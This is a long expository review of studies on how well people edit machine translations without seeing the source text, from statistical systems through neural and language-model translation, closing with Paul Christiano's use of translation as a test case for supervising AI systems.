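Without the source, the translators left about as many surface errors as in the other tasks, but more than seven times as many content errors as when they edited with the source. They left 2.23 content errors per text, or roughly one every 45 to 65 words. Most of these were wrong information (1.95 per text), while additions and omissions were rare.

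The logging program counted about 306 changes, in characters and words, for these editors, compared with 1,117 in translation from scratch. The editors had far fewer opportunities to mistype, so the small difference in surface errors does not show that they proofread better. The program also had no spell checker, which probably raised the count of surface errors for translators who typed more. The gap in content errors is too large for these details to explain, and it is consistent with the forum volunteers' fidelity scores, most of which were lower without the source.

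Some of the content errors were minor. One text describes Steven Spielberg's withdrawal from the Beijing Olympics as "a gesture sure to rattle the Chinese Government". An editor called it a "much-noticed" gesture, which is probably true but omits the effect on the government.

A more serious error concerned Sudan. According to the English text, the International Criminal Court had charged a Sudanese government minister with crimes against humanity. In the edited German, the government had instead been invited to a ministerial meeting about human rights violations, organised by the court.

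The probable cause is the German word *geladen*, which appears in the edited sentence. It means "charged" when applied to a battery, but normally means "invited" when applied to people. If the system used it to translate the English "charged", the editor had to make sense of a minister, a court, crimes against humanity and an apparent invitation, and built a plausible sentence from them. An editor could have recovered the meaning by thinking of the English word behind *geladen*, or by considering that the court tries people and does not host meetings of ministers. This error was therefore hard to repair but not impossible, whereas the missing words about free calls could not be recovered.

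The same is true of an editor who wrote that hunter-gatherer societies rarely have "tourist guides, office workers, and artisans". The English has "full-time leaders, bureaucrats, or artisans", and the German *Führer* can mean a leader or a guide. The context made "guide" very unlikely, since the text began by describing such societies as nomadic. Nitzke's view that translators are not to blame for content errors is fair when an editor accepts a wrong date, but it is too generous here, because any attentive reader of German could have questioned the tourist guides.

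### One thing the editors did better

Čulo, Nitzke and two colleagues had earlier looked at four aspects of translation in examples from this data. According to Nitzke, editing without the source handled idiom, consistent wording and word order well but failed to preserve the meaning.

Čulo (2014), in *Approaching Machine Translation from Translation Studies*, describes an example concerning consistency of wording, apparently from the same experiment. An English news story has the headline "Killer nurse receives four life sentences", and the next sentence makes clear that the nurse is a man who killed four of "his" patients. German has different words for a female nurse (*Krankenschwester*) and a male one (*Krankenpfleger*), and the machine translation used the female word both times. All seven editors who worked without the source corrected both. Of the eight who could see the English, four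 corrected the second but left the female word in the headline.

With such small groups, this could be luck. If editors in both groups were equally prone to the mistake, all four instances would fall in the group with the source about one time in twenty. But the way the editors worked could plausibly explain the difference. Three of the seven editors without the source read the whole German text before changing anything, and the other four came back to the word after starting elsewhere. Čulo speculates that editors with two texts to compare have less attention left for consistency, or rely on the machine more than they realise.

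The correction was possible because the answer was in the German word for "his". In what seems to be the same article, the English says that the victims "could be considered a burden to hospital staff". An editor without the source wrote that the killer himself had considered them a burden. Nothing in the German text gave reason to doubt this, since one would expect it of a man who had murdered his patients.

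### Experience and searching

Nitzke expected experience to make little difference, and she found no significant effect. She scored each participant's experience as their years of studying translation plus twice their years of professional work, and the scores ranged from 2 to 45. Their correlation was 0.01 with the number of surface errors and −0.06 with the number of content errors, where 0 means no relationship.

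A group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience, and the score measures only one kind of experience. Probably few of the participants had practised editing without the source, and only a third had edited machine translation at all. Nitzke suggests that the task may have more in common with proofreading than with translating, but she did not ask how much proofreading the participants had done or measure their subject knowledge. The result does undermine the idea that an experienced translator can sense what the original said. In terms of the formula, years of translating should improve a person's sense of which English sentences could have produced a strange German one, but these translators either did not gain much of that sense or did not use it.

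The screen recordings suggest that many translators did not try. In 51% of the sessions without the source, the translator looked nothing up online, compared with 19% of the sessions in which they translated from scratch. The professionals skipped this research more often (60%) than the semi-professionals (43.5%). On average, translators researched 1.4 words or phrases per text without the source, 2.8 when they edited with it, and 5.3 when they translated from scratch.

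Nitzke concludes that editing without the source requires less research. Another explanation is that translators notice fewer words to research when they can't see the source. They know to look up an unfamiliar English word, but have no such prompt to check a wrong German word that fits its sentence. When they edited with the source, they also started from a complete German text, but they researched twice as many words.

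When they did search, they made 2.7 lookups per problem, compared with 1.5 in the other tasks. An editor who does not have the English word must first guess it. Some looked up the German word in a bilingual dictionary, then looked up each English candidate to see which had another German translation that would make sense. This is a practical way to estimate which English word could have produced the German one, but only for editors who know the source language. It would have led from *geladen* to "charged".

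Other participants pasted the German into Google Translate to recover something like the English original, which nobody did in the other tasks. They did not know that Google Translate had also produced the German. Nitzke wonders whether another system would have been less helpful. A system that confuses two words in one direction may well confuse them in the other, which would restore the right English word by accident. It could equally produce an English sentence that matches the faulty German and so appears to confirm it. Three participants read news reports about the same events. None found the original article, but an editor could have learned from a report about Sudan that a minister faced charges, which is the kind of knowledge a subject expert would have.

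The translators were less satisfied with their work when they edited without the source. On a scale from −2 (highly dissatisfied) to 2 (highly satisfied), the professionals rated their work at −0.68 without the source and 0.18 with it. The semi-professionals gave ratings of 0.08 and 0.67. The professionals were less satisfied in both tasks, although experience was not associated with the number of errors. Because the questions covered each task as a whole, the ratings do not show whether the editor who wrote that the Sudanese government was going to a conference doubted that sentence.

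## From 2016: neural translation and errors that read well

Neural systems made far fewer errors than statistical ones, but they also produced much less of the broken grammar that had alerted monolingual editors to errors. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, compared two Google translations into Japanese of the same 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. The statistical version, from a 2014 experiment, contained 43 errors, 31 of them major. The neural version, from June 2017, contained 27, 10 of them major.

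Mistranslation was the most common kind of error in both the statistical and neural versions. But the statistical version also had many untranslated words, over-literal phrases and grammatical errors, which Yamada considers easy for people to spot and correct. The mix of errors in the neural version was closer to that in students' own translations. In one English sentence, Gil Amelio, who ran Apple in 1996, "turned to NeXT Computer" for a replacement when the company failed to deliver its new operating system. In the neural Japanese he moves to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese reads naturally, and someone without the English would have to know Apple's history to question it.

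### How often a wrong meaning looks right

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, estimated how often systems produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. They built 36 systems, half of them neural, to translate TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. A program scored how natural each translation was and how closely it matched the reference translation. The neural systems consistently produced more of these errors than the statistical ones, though always in fewer than 2% of segments. Some of the faulty translations had nothing to do with the source text. One neural system turned a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young into "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed". Further training on TED talks reduced such errors.

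The 2% figure covers only extreme cases. The researchers used pairs of unrelated sentences to decide what counted as a wrong meaning, so a translation with one wrong date or a missing "not" would have passed as accurate.

Human readers found many more misleading errors. *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) used 222 English film and product reviews that Google, Bing and Amazon had translated into Croatian and Serbian. Researchers and students in computational linguistics first read only the translations and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked every change of meaning. Of the 1,963 words with a seriously wrong meaning, the readers had found 30% perfectly clear on the first reading and another 25% only slightly difficult. One translation,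 for example, changed a mummy's ghost into a mother's ghost.

Omissions were harder to notice. The readers had suspected only about 12% of the actual omissions before they saw the English. They were fluent in English, which may have helped them guess the original wording behind an odd phrase, so people who knew no English might have noticed even less.

The readers made the opposite mistake about as often. They could not understand 660 words that had the right meaning, and they found 588 wrong words perfectly clear. In a third of the 660 cases, an error elsewhere in the sentence caused the confusion. An editor who relied on such impressions would rewrite correct words and leave wrong ones alone. The type of error did little to predict whether it would mislead readers. Ambiguous words, like the one that produced the mother's ghost, made up about a quarter of both the wrong words that seemed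 clear and the wrong words that made no sense.

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, asked 63 professional translators to judge neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi or Korean. Before seeing the original, the translators rated how likely each segment was to match the original's meaning. Depending on the language, 19% to 26% of the segments they later found inadequate had seemed believable. The researchers chose systems likely to make such errors and counted any segment with a below-average score as inadequate, so these shares would not hold for other systems.

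The ratings show that readers consider whether a sentence makes sense as well as whether it is grammatical. The translators found "we need a human body. we should eat it" fluent but not believable. The Arabic system had the best accuracy scores of the three, but also the highest share of believable errors. The researchers suggest that its larger training data may have improved its translations while making its mistakes more convincing.

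### Which errors cost a system its readers' trust

In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". According to Martindale and colleagues, the officers did not consult an Arabic speaker first.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how different errors affect trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages, supposedly all from one system. After each translation, people rated their trust in the system, read a human translation of the same passage, and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good translations first, second, third and fifth. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one meant to have roughly the right meaning, and 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

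The researchers expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. In an earlier face-recognition experiment, people had lost more trust in a computer when they accepted its wrong suggestion than when they rejected it. Instead, the clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, while the misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the result for the group that saw only good translations. Even after reading the human version, people trusted the misleading translation itself about as much as before (3.11 against 3.00).

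This was a pilot study with one example of each kind of error. The clumsy example was so garbled that half the people who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it, so participants may have been reacting to more than bad style. Nobody checked whether the participants who saw the misleading translation realised that the human version contradicted it, and they had nothing at stake. Readers who miss a contradiction between two texts are even less likely to suspect an error when they have only one.

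### Students who could see the source text

Student editors often missed neural errors even when they had the source text, so its absence cannot be the only reason these errors are hard to notice.

In Yamada's experiment, 28 students of English at Kansai University corrected the neural translation with the English original beside it. On average they corrected 6.8 of the 10 major errors, or 68%. An earlier group of 43 students had corrected 24.1 of the 31 major errors in the statistical version, or 78%. Yamada links the lower rate to the similarity between neural errors and the students' own, but the gap amounts to about one of the 10 errors per student, and his conclusion reports no significant difference in the correction rate. The finished neural texts were still more accurate, with an average of 3.2 major errors left instead of 6.9, because the neural translation had fewer errors to begin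 with.

The sentence about Amelio accounted for 38% of the errors that remained in the neural group's texts, and the students had changed it less than most sentences. In another sentence, Jobs "was credited in Toy Story (1995) as an executive producer", but the Japanese translation called him a member. Some students changed this to say that he had invested money. Jobs had invested in the company that made the film, but that is not what "credited" means. These students had the English in front of them but did not know this sense of the word, so they guessed from what they knew about Jobs, much as a monolingual editor would.

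Other students could read the source text well but spent little time on it. In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues gave 20 master's students of translation in Geneva an English news article that DeepL had translated into French or Italian in February 2020. For half of the article, the screen showed the English first and the students had to click to see the translation. For the other half, it showed the translation first. When the English came first, students spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each segment before clicking, about as long as it takes to read one. When the translation came first, they spent 57.8 seconds, and most began looking things up or editing before they displayed the English. Some finished the whole segment before displaying it. Volkart and colleagues call this "almost" monolingual post-editing.

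Yet showing the English first made no difference to accuracy, as the students corrected about half of the errors either way (50.5% and 50.0%). The experiment doesn't show how much the English helped, because the students could consult it in both halves. Measuring that would require a group without access to it.

### Neural output with and without the source

*Towards acquiring post-editing abilities through research-informed practical tasks* (Pavlović and Antunović, 2021) describes a task in which 44 translation students at the University of Zagreb edited a Croatian translation of a short English medical summary about how to tell patients that they have schizophrenia. Google's neural system had produced the translation in January 2018. Nineteen students had the English throughout. The other 25 worked from the Croatian alone for 22 minutes and then received the English for a final 12. None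 of the students could use the internet or a dictionary.

The researchers identified 41 definite errors, 24 of language and 17 of meaning, and counted an error as noticed if the student tried to correct it. The table gives the average percentage of these errors that each group noticed.

| | Language errors | Meaning errors |
|---|---|---|
| After 22 minutes, with the English | 55% | 62% |
| After 22 minutes, without the English | 67% | 50% |
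| After 34 minutes, with the English throughout | 64% | 72% |
| After 34 minutes, with the English only for the last 12 | 71% | 69% |

After 22 minutes, both groups had noticed almost the same number of errors, 24.6 without the English and 23.8 with it. The students without it had noticed about two fewer meaning errors and three more language errors. Pavlović and Antunović suggest that these students could give the Croatian their full attention. Čulo gave the same explanation for why editors without the source did better with the killer nurse. There were too few errors of each type to test the difference statistically with any reliability.

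The students could reach the end of the text in the first 10 minutes, but by then they had noticed only 39% of the errors, compared with 60% after 22 minutes. The system had translated a medical trial as a court trial. In the first 10 minutes, 40% of the students missed this, whether or not they had the English, but almost everyone found it in the end.

A less obvious error was in a sentence about how best to "disclose a diagnosis". The Croatian translation used a verb meaning "discover" but was otherwise correct. After 22 minutes, 46% of the students without the English had missed the error, compared with 19% of those with it. When the first group received the English, 36% still left the verb unchanged. They may have read the English mainly to settle doubts they already had, and they had none about this sentence.

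Students who noticed an error often could not correct it. The system translated "study-based register" as "study-based study", an obvious error, but only one student corrected it without the English. Once the whole group could read the right answer, 21% still did not use it, compared with 5% of the students who had the English from the start.

The percentages in the table are therefore higher than the share of errors the students repaired. They are also inflated because the researchers chose the 41 errors from places that at least one student had edited, so the list leaves out any error that all 44 students missed. Counting attempts may partly explain why the source made less difference here than in Nitzke's experiment, which counted the errors left in finished texts.

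No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments by Koehn, Schwartz, or Koponen and Salmi with neural output, although a small study could easily have been missed. The Zagreb study is the closest substitute, but its participants could all read English and worked without the English text for only 22 minutes. There is little data on how often people who do not know the source language fix, miss or introduce errors in neural translations.

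### Programs that edit without the source

Researchers have also built software that edits translations, so they can compare nearly identical editors with and without the source. Chatterjee, Weller and colleagues (2015) did this for statistical translation in *Exploring the Planet of the APEs* (APE stands for automatic post-editing). They used software manuals that Autodesk had machine-translated from English into six languages and professional translators had corrected. One program learned from about 12,000 pairs of raw and corrected sentences, treating raw German, for example, as a foreign language to translate into good German. A second program did the same, but with each raw word tagged with the English word it translated.

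Both programs improved the output in all six languages. The raw German needed 46.5 edits per 100 words to match the translators' version. The program without the source reduced this to 43.1, and the one with the English reduced it to 42.8. Across the six languages, adding the English lowered the edit rate by only a further 0.2 to 0.5 points. This may understate the value of the English, because tagging splits each word into several rarer combinations and leaves the program fewer examples of each. The program without the source had also been trained on thousands of corrections of the same system's mistakes, an advantage that human monolingual editors rarely have.

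Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a neural post-editing model without human corrections. They machine-translated up to 216 million German news sentences into English and back, then trained the model to recover each original sentence from the round-trip translation. The model could then edit any system's German output without the English source.

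This program could repair an error if the rest of the sentence pointed to the correction. In a sentence about attackers who beat someone with a club, the translation used the German word for a club that people join. The beating indicated a weapon, so the program replaced the word with the one for a truncheon. In the example of the clinic that closes on 14 May, the rest of the sentence would not show that "4 May" was wrong.

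Raters who could see the English then judged whether the German contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of sentences that passed for news texts originally written in English.

| | 2016 test set | 2017 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Basic translation system | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| The same, after automatic editing | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Stronger translation system | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| The same, after automatic editing | 96.2% | 96.4% |
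| Human translation | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Freitag and colleagues describe the edited text as consistently more accurate, but the gains are small, and on texts first written in German, editing the stronger system's output lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Most of the errors that separated the machine translations from the human ones remained. The program also changed much of the wording. On the 2016 texts first written in English, its edits to the basic system's output lowered the BLEU score from 38.2 to 32.2, although the raters found the edited German slightly more fluent. A program like this could therefore make a human monolingual editor's work harder by removing awkward phrases that would have drawn attention to the remaining errors.

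### Asking a language model for more natural French

A language model can be told to avoid awkward phrases from the start. In September 2025, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026, *BlAInded by Fluency*) had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial on the future of the European Union into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other also asked for varied wording and natural French, without constructions copied from English. Two experienced translators found 31 errors in the plain version and 24 in the natural one, though they considered some of the latter more serious.

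Twelve master's students of translation, with little training in post-editing, then edited the texts, six working on each version. In the plain version, they left 49.2% of the errors untouched, close to what Volkart and colleagues had found with DeepL, and successfully corrected 30.6%. In the natural version, they left 70.8% untouched and successfully corrected 15.2%. The natural version started with seven fewer errors, but after editing it still had about 20 on average, compared with 21 or 22 in the plain version.

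The English editorial mentions a war that has "horrified European populations". In the natural French version, the war has deeply shocked public opinion, but the word "European" is missing, and three of the six students did not restore it. Scourneau and De Faria Pires think that the students may have trusted the fluent text too much, or paid less attention because it needed less rewriting. They also accept that the two groups may have differed in vigilance despite random assignment, which is a real possibility with only six students per version and one editorial. The results do not separate meaning errors from language errors, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors would have misled a reader.

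Language models can also edit existing translations, but the one experiment on this that Scourneau and De Faria Pires discuss in detail concerns style. When Scourneau told GPT-4o to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure while editing, it produced less varied vocabulary than with a more general instruction. Those measurements do not show whether the model repaired errors of meaning, or whether access to the source text would have helped it repair more.

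## 2025 and 2026: what people notice in translations they cannot check

Machine translation is now good enough that evaluators have trouble finding texts hard enough to test it. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, describes an older test set of English texts translated into 55 languages and dialects as mostly "solved" by the best systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers used a program to select news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts that looked difficult. Even on these texts, professional annotators placed the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14.

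Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates that year's results from the published ratings. Annotators had marked each error as minor or major and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first. Machine output that people corrected ranked second when the researchers averaged over documents, but eighth, behind six automatic systems, when they averaged over segments. The ranks are approximate because annotators did not rate every system on the same segments.

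Translations of these difficult texts still contained many errors. Kanojia and colleagues entered a system that chose one of up to 26 machine translations of each document, and it ranked 13th of 44 when results were averaged over segments. Its translations had 0.55 major errors per segment, compared with 0.30 in the human translations from scratch and 0.36 in the corrected machine output. A segment could be a short piece of text from a computer program or a whole speech transcript. The annotators did not record the type of each error, so nobody can tell from these data how many were errors of meaning.

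*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most of the leading models mistranslated. Contributors submitted them with rules stating what a correct translation had to get right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules for 37% to 44% of a selection of 911 texts, depending on which language model checked the translations. Because contributors were looking for failures, these figures don't measure the error rate on ordinary text.

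One of the English sentences is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry* (female nurses). A Czech editor who could not see the English could question *sestry*, because the Czech sentence also mentions the men's record. The German editors who corrected the sex of the killer nurse had a similar clue.

Even bilingual readers seem to have overlooked some of these errors. Twenty-two people fluent in both languages rated a sample of the translations, first without the contributors' rules and then with them. Without the rules, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 77.0 out of 100 and the human translations 81.4. With the rules, Gemini's average fell to 68.1 and the human translations' average rose to 90.8. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the raters and the contributors may have disagreed about which problems matter,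 which could explain part of the change.

Two recent studies measured whether people with little or no knowledge of the source language noticed translation errors and whether they relied on the translation anyway. Neither study asked participants to edit, but the findings are relevant to editing because an editor cannot deliberately correct an error without noticing it. Both studies let participants see or hear the source, as Koehn's did.

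### Museum visitors and a lost item

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, visitors said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the place in the message, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. Of the visitors, 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they knew it very well.

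The first and last translations were correct, and the two in between contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to three groups, each of which saw a different kind of error. One group saw language errors, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where "aol" should be "tree". Another saw meaning errors that still led to the right picture, and the third saw meaning errors that led to the wrong one.

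The same mistranslation could be harmless or misleading depending on the pictures. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens", but the English version was "There were several girls in glasses." *Chicas* can also mean "girls". For one group, the correct picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the error did no harm. For another, the correct picture showed several framed screens and the wrong one showed an audience watching a film of a girl in glasses, so the translation fit the wrong picture better.

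The table summarises the results. "Noticed" means that visitors rated the faulty translations significantly worse than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Language errors | Meaning errors | Choice of picture after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not noticed | Not noticed | Less accurate |
| Some | Noticed | Not noticed | Less accurate |
| High | Noticed | Noticed | No significant change |

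Surprisingly, people without Spanish did not notice the language errors, which native English speakers had caught when the researchers checked the materials. The group may have been too small to detect a modest difference in ratings, since only about 21 people saw each kind of error if the 63 visitors were spread evenly. But the highly proficient group was even smaller, and its differences were large enough to detect.

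The wording of the question may matter more. The native speakers judged the fluency of the English, while the visitors saw a Spanish sentence and judged whether the translation seemed correct. Someone who knows no Spanish could reasonably answer "unclear" every time, even for a perfect translation, so their ratings would not differ. Visitors with less Spanish did give lower ratings overall, which fits this explanation. A monolingual editor's task is closer to that of the native speakers, and editors in earlier experiments corrected many language errors. The visitors' ratings therefore don't show that an editor without Spanish would leave "aol" in a text.

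More worryingly, visitors with some Spanish rated translations with meaning errors about as highly as correct ones, even though they could see the original. This group made up 78% of the sample and probably ranged from people who remembered a few words to people who could hold a conversation, so some may have done much better than the group average.

In the researchers' statistical model, misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation. At that rate, someone who would choose correctly nine times out of ten with a correct translation would do so only about half the time with a misleading one. The effect depended on how much Spanish the visitor knew, so this is a rough guide to its size, not a figure for any one group.

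Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the type of error made no significant difference to confidence. People about to choose the wrong picture because of a bad translation were therefore about as confident, on average, as people with a correct one. This is a bad sign for triage, although an expert reading a whole document has more information than a visitor reading one sentence.

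### Comparing words in a language one cannot read

Xiao and colleagues also asked visitors how they had judged the translations. Those who knew Spanish well mostly relied on that knowledge. Those who knew less were more likely to compare the Spanish and English texts, and visitors who had seen misleading errors were especially likely to report this. The researchers think that losing points prompted them to look harder, but looking harder did not help those who knew little Spanish.

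Two of the messages may show why. In one, the translation renders *auditorio* as "classroom". An English speaker who knows no Spanish could guess that *auditorio* means "auditorium" and catch the error. In another, *Vi una historia cobrar vida* means "I saw a story come to life", but the translation has "history" instead of "story". Guessing the same way would seem to confirm this mistake, because *historia* looks like "history" and can also mean that.

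Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language rely too much on translations because they cannot evaluate them and do not know what else to do, not because they are confident the translations are right. The confidence ratings support this. But visitors had to pick a picture and could not ask a Spanish speaker or decline to answer. Their only alternative to relying on a doubtful translation was to guess, so relying on it was sensible.

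At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translation system again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 for those who had seen harmless meaning errors, 2.90 for misleading ones and 2.81 for language errors. Both lower averages differ significantly from the first, but the differences are small. In Martindale and Carpuat's 2018 pilot, a misleading translation had hardly reduced trust. Unlike the people in that pilot, the museum visitors found out at once that they had made a wrong choice, which may be why misleading errors made them slightly less willing to use the system again.

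The study's main weakness is that the researchers made the errors on purpose. They drew unusual outputs from language models and fed in Spanish sentences with misspellings or missing words, then kept the results that suited the pictures. Each visitor saw only two faulty translations, and the whole study used 12. Some would make a careful reader suspicious whatever the original said. "Write letters and signs of many languages", for example, is an odd way to describe where one has been, but the researchers counted it as a meaning error. A current system would rarely produce "aol" for "tree", and its real mistakes might be easier or harder to notice. The findings show how knowing the source language changes what people notice, but not how often people detect errors in modern translations.

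The setting may also affect how carefully people read. Xiao and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study at a language museum may read more carefully than most, but that having nothing at stake may make people less careful. Machine translation also has more serious uses. The researchers cite a 2024 report by Lucas Nunes Vieira on British public services, where professionals frequently use machine translation at work without formal training.

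### Choosing which sentences to send to a professional

The museum study could not show whether people improve with practice, since each visitor saw only four messages. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people a longer task that resembles triage, with real errors from a translation system.

Participants heard 16 French passages, sentence by sentence, and read an English translation by Whisper, a widely used speech system. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a language model would answer using only the English text. First, participants could send any sentence to a "professional", which replaced the machine translation with a correct one. Because the model answered the question, participants could not use their own general knowledge to make up for a bad translation.

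If the program answered correctly, the participant earned

reward = 12 × (1 − share of sentences sent)

For a four-sentence passage, participants earned nine points if they sent one sentence and six if they sent two. They lost six points if the program answered wrongly. Eleven of the passages had errors serious enough to make the program answer wrongly, and the other five were safe to accept. Usually only one sentence was faulty, so the best strategy was to find it and send nothing else.

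Han and colleagues grouped the participants by their level of French (13 basic, 18 intermediate and 14 fluent), then fitted a line to each group's results over the 16 questions. The table shows the average change from one question to the next.

| | Basic | Intermediate | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (points) | −0.002 | +0.196 | +0.163 |
| Correct answers (percentage points) | +0.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

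Over the whole task, the intermediate group's line rises by about three points per question and the fluent group's by about two and a half, while the basic group's is flat. People with basic French got more answers right as they went on, but they did so by sending more sentences, which offset the gain. They became more cautious but no better at telling which sentences were wrong.

Their final scores were low too. The basic group averaged 38.5 points, the intermediate group 40.5 and the fluent group 57.0, while a perfect player would have earned 159 if every passage had four sentences. Accepting every translation would have earned −6 points, and sending every sentence would have earned 0. People with basic French did only somewhat better than chance, since sending a random half of the sentences in each passage would earn about 30 points on average if each of the 11 faulty passages had one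 faulty sentence. The safe passages would bring in six points each, and the wins and losses on the faulty ones would cancel out.

Participants rated their own French, and the researchers then moved some of them up or down according to how closely their judgements of translation quality matched an automatic score. Someone who reported intermediate French but judged translations badly could end up in the basic group. The adjustment is reasonable, since people often misjudge their own language ability, but it makes the basic group look worse at judging translations. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect that skill rather than knowledge of French.

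However, the group probably knew more French than a typical monolingual editor, because "basic" covered the lowest three of five levels and the researchers recruited people partly for their French. The passages were also speech, so some errors came from the system misrecognizing words. A person who understands the audio can catch these errors, but an editor of written text would never encounter them.

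Participants most easily learned to react to translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and to errors caused by noisy speech or words that sound alike. When Han and colleagues asked participants what they had learned to look for, the most common answer was unnatural, word-for-word translation. Looking for this helps when a system's mistakes sound awkward, but it helps less when the system is more fluent. Participants had the most trouble learning that the system did worse on sport than on science, which can't be seen from any single sentence.

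### Transcripts and highlighted errors

Han and colleagues also tested two aids. A third of the participants saw the speech system's French transcript, another third saw suspected errors highlighted in the English, and the rest had neither. The table gives average final scores and the share of questions that the program answered correctly.

| | Basic | Intermediate | Fluent | All | Correct answers |
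|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| French transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

The transcript helped people with intermediate French, whose score nearly doubled. They could see where the system had misheard something, even if they had not caught it in the audio. It did not help people with basic French, probably because they could not read it well enough. Fluent speakers scored lower with it, and the researchers suggest that they relied on the text and listened less closely. The intermediate group's gain is statistically significant, but each average comes from only four to six people, so the other differences could easily be due to chance.

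Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest overall score. Participants often sent any sentence that contained a highlight, so they caught more errors but lost points on many unnecessary translations. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance. Whether it matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. Participants lost six points for a wrong answer in this game, but a hospital might gladly pay for a few extra translations to avoid one dangerous error. However, a user who simply follows the highlights will miss any error the program doesn't highlight.

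These highlights were also better than an editor could expect in practice, because xCOMET, the program that produced them, compared each machine translation with a correct English version. Anyone who had that version would not need the highlights. Kanojia and colleagues tested xCOMET without a correct version on translations from the 2025 WMT evaluation. It marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.72, so people who sent every highlighted sentence would send nearly everything. It also tended to label errors major or critical where people labeled them minor. The number of marks correlated only weakly with how people rated a translation (−0.14).

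Automatic scoring can also miss obvious errors. Kanojia and colleagues used two other scoring programs to choose the best of many translations, and for 54 of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, nearly always fluent Russian. An editor who knew only Kazakh would have noticed immediately. Programs and monolingual editors evidently miss different errors, so combining them might work better than either alone, but these experiments did not test that.

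*North Small Translate* uses a large language model as the judge instead, on the grounds that older scoring programs no longer track human ratings well. Zouhar and colleagues found that such judges can be far too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations of the texts satisfied all the contributors' rules only about two times in five, yet six language models gave the same translations average scores from 72 to 95 out of 100. The researchers point out that the judging model may miss an error for the same reason that the translating model made it.

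The judges did much better with specific rules. A language model could usually answer correctly when told to check whether the Czech word for "nurses" implied that they were women, and so could a person who was unable to translate the sentence. The rules helped the translating models even more. On average, these models satisfied the rules for 7.2% of texts without seeing them and 89.8% after reading them. When the models wrote their own rules before translating, the figure was 12.9%. They could seldom predict the errors, but could avoid most of them once someone had pointed them out. An editor with such rules could catch many errors without reading the source, but someone who knew the correct translation would have to write the rules first.

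Marking suspected errors can also lead an editor to damage a correct text. Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit translations with the source text in view. Given only the automatic scores, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents and lost some details, such as numbers, that the raw output had preserved. Adding xCOMET's marks made this slightly worse, because the model changed correct numbers that were marked. It preserved more details than the raw output only when the researchers told it that the marks were unreliable and to check each one against the source before changing anything. A monolingual editor can also distrust the marks, but can't check them against the source.

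## 2020 to 2026: translation as a test case for supervising AI

An editor who can't read the source language is supervising a system that handles that language better than they do. AI safety researchers expect people to supervise systems that surpass them in some respect more and more often, and some have used translation to think about this problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, set it out in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020).

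He imagines a language model trained on plenty of English and Klingon, with no translations between the two and nobody who speaks both. The model writes fluently in either language, so in some sense it must have learned what Klingon words mean. The difficulty is training it to explain those meanings to an English speaker. It could give a tentative description instead of a neat translation, for example that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog.

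In the usual training method, people compare two answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. But an English speaker who sees two explanations of a Klingon sentence cannot tell which is right. Another method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. Suppose one model claims the word *qapla* means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success". They could quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is only weak evidence, and the models would have to agree on what the rest of the passage means to interpret it. A model may also be unable to cite its evidence, just as a person who translates Spanish well cannot list all the texts from which they learned a word.

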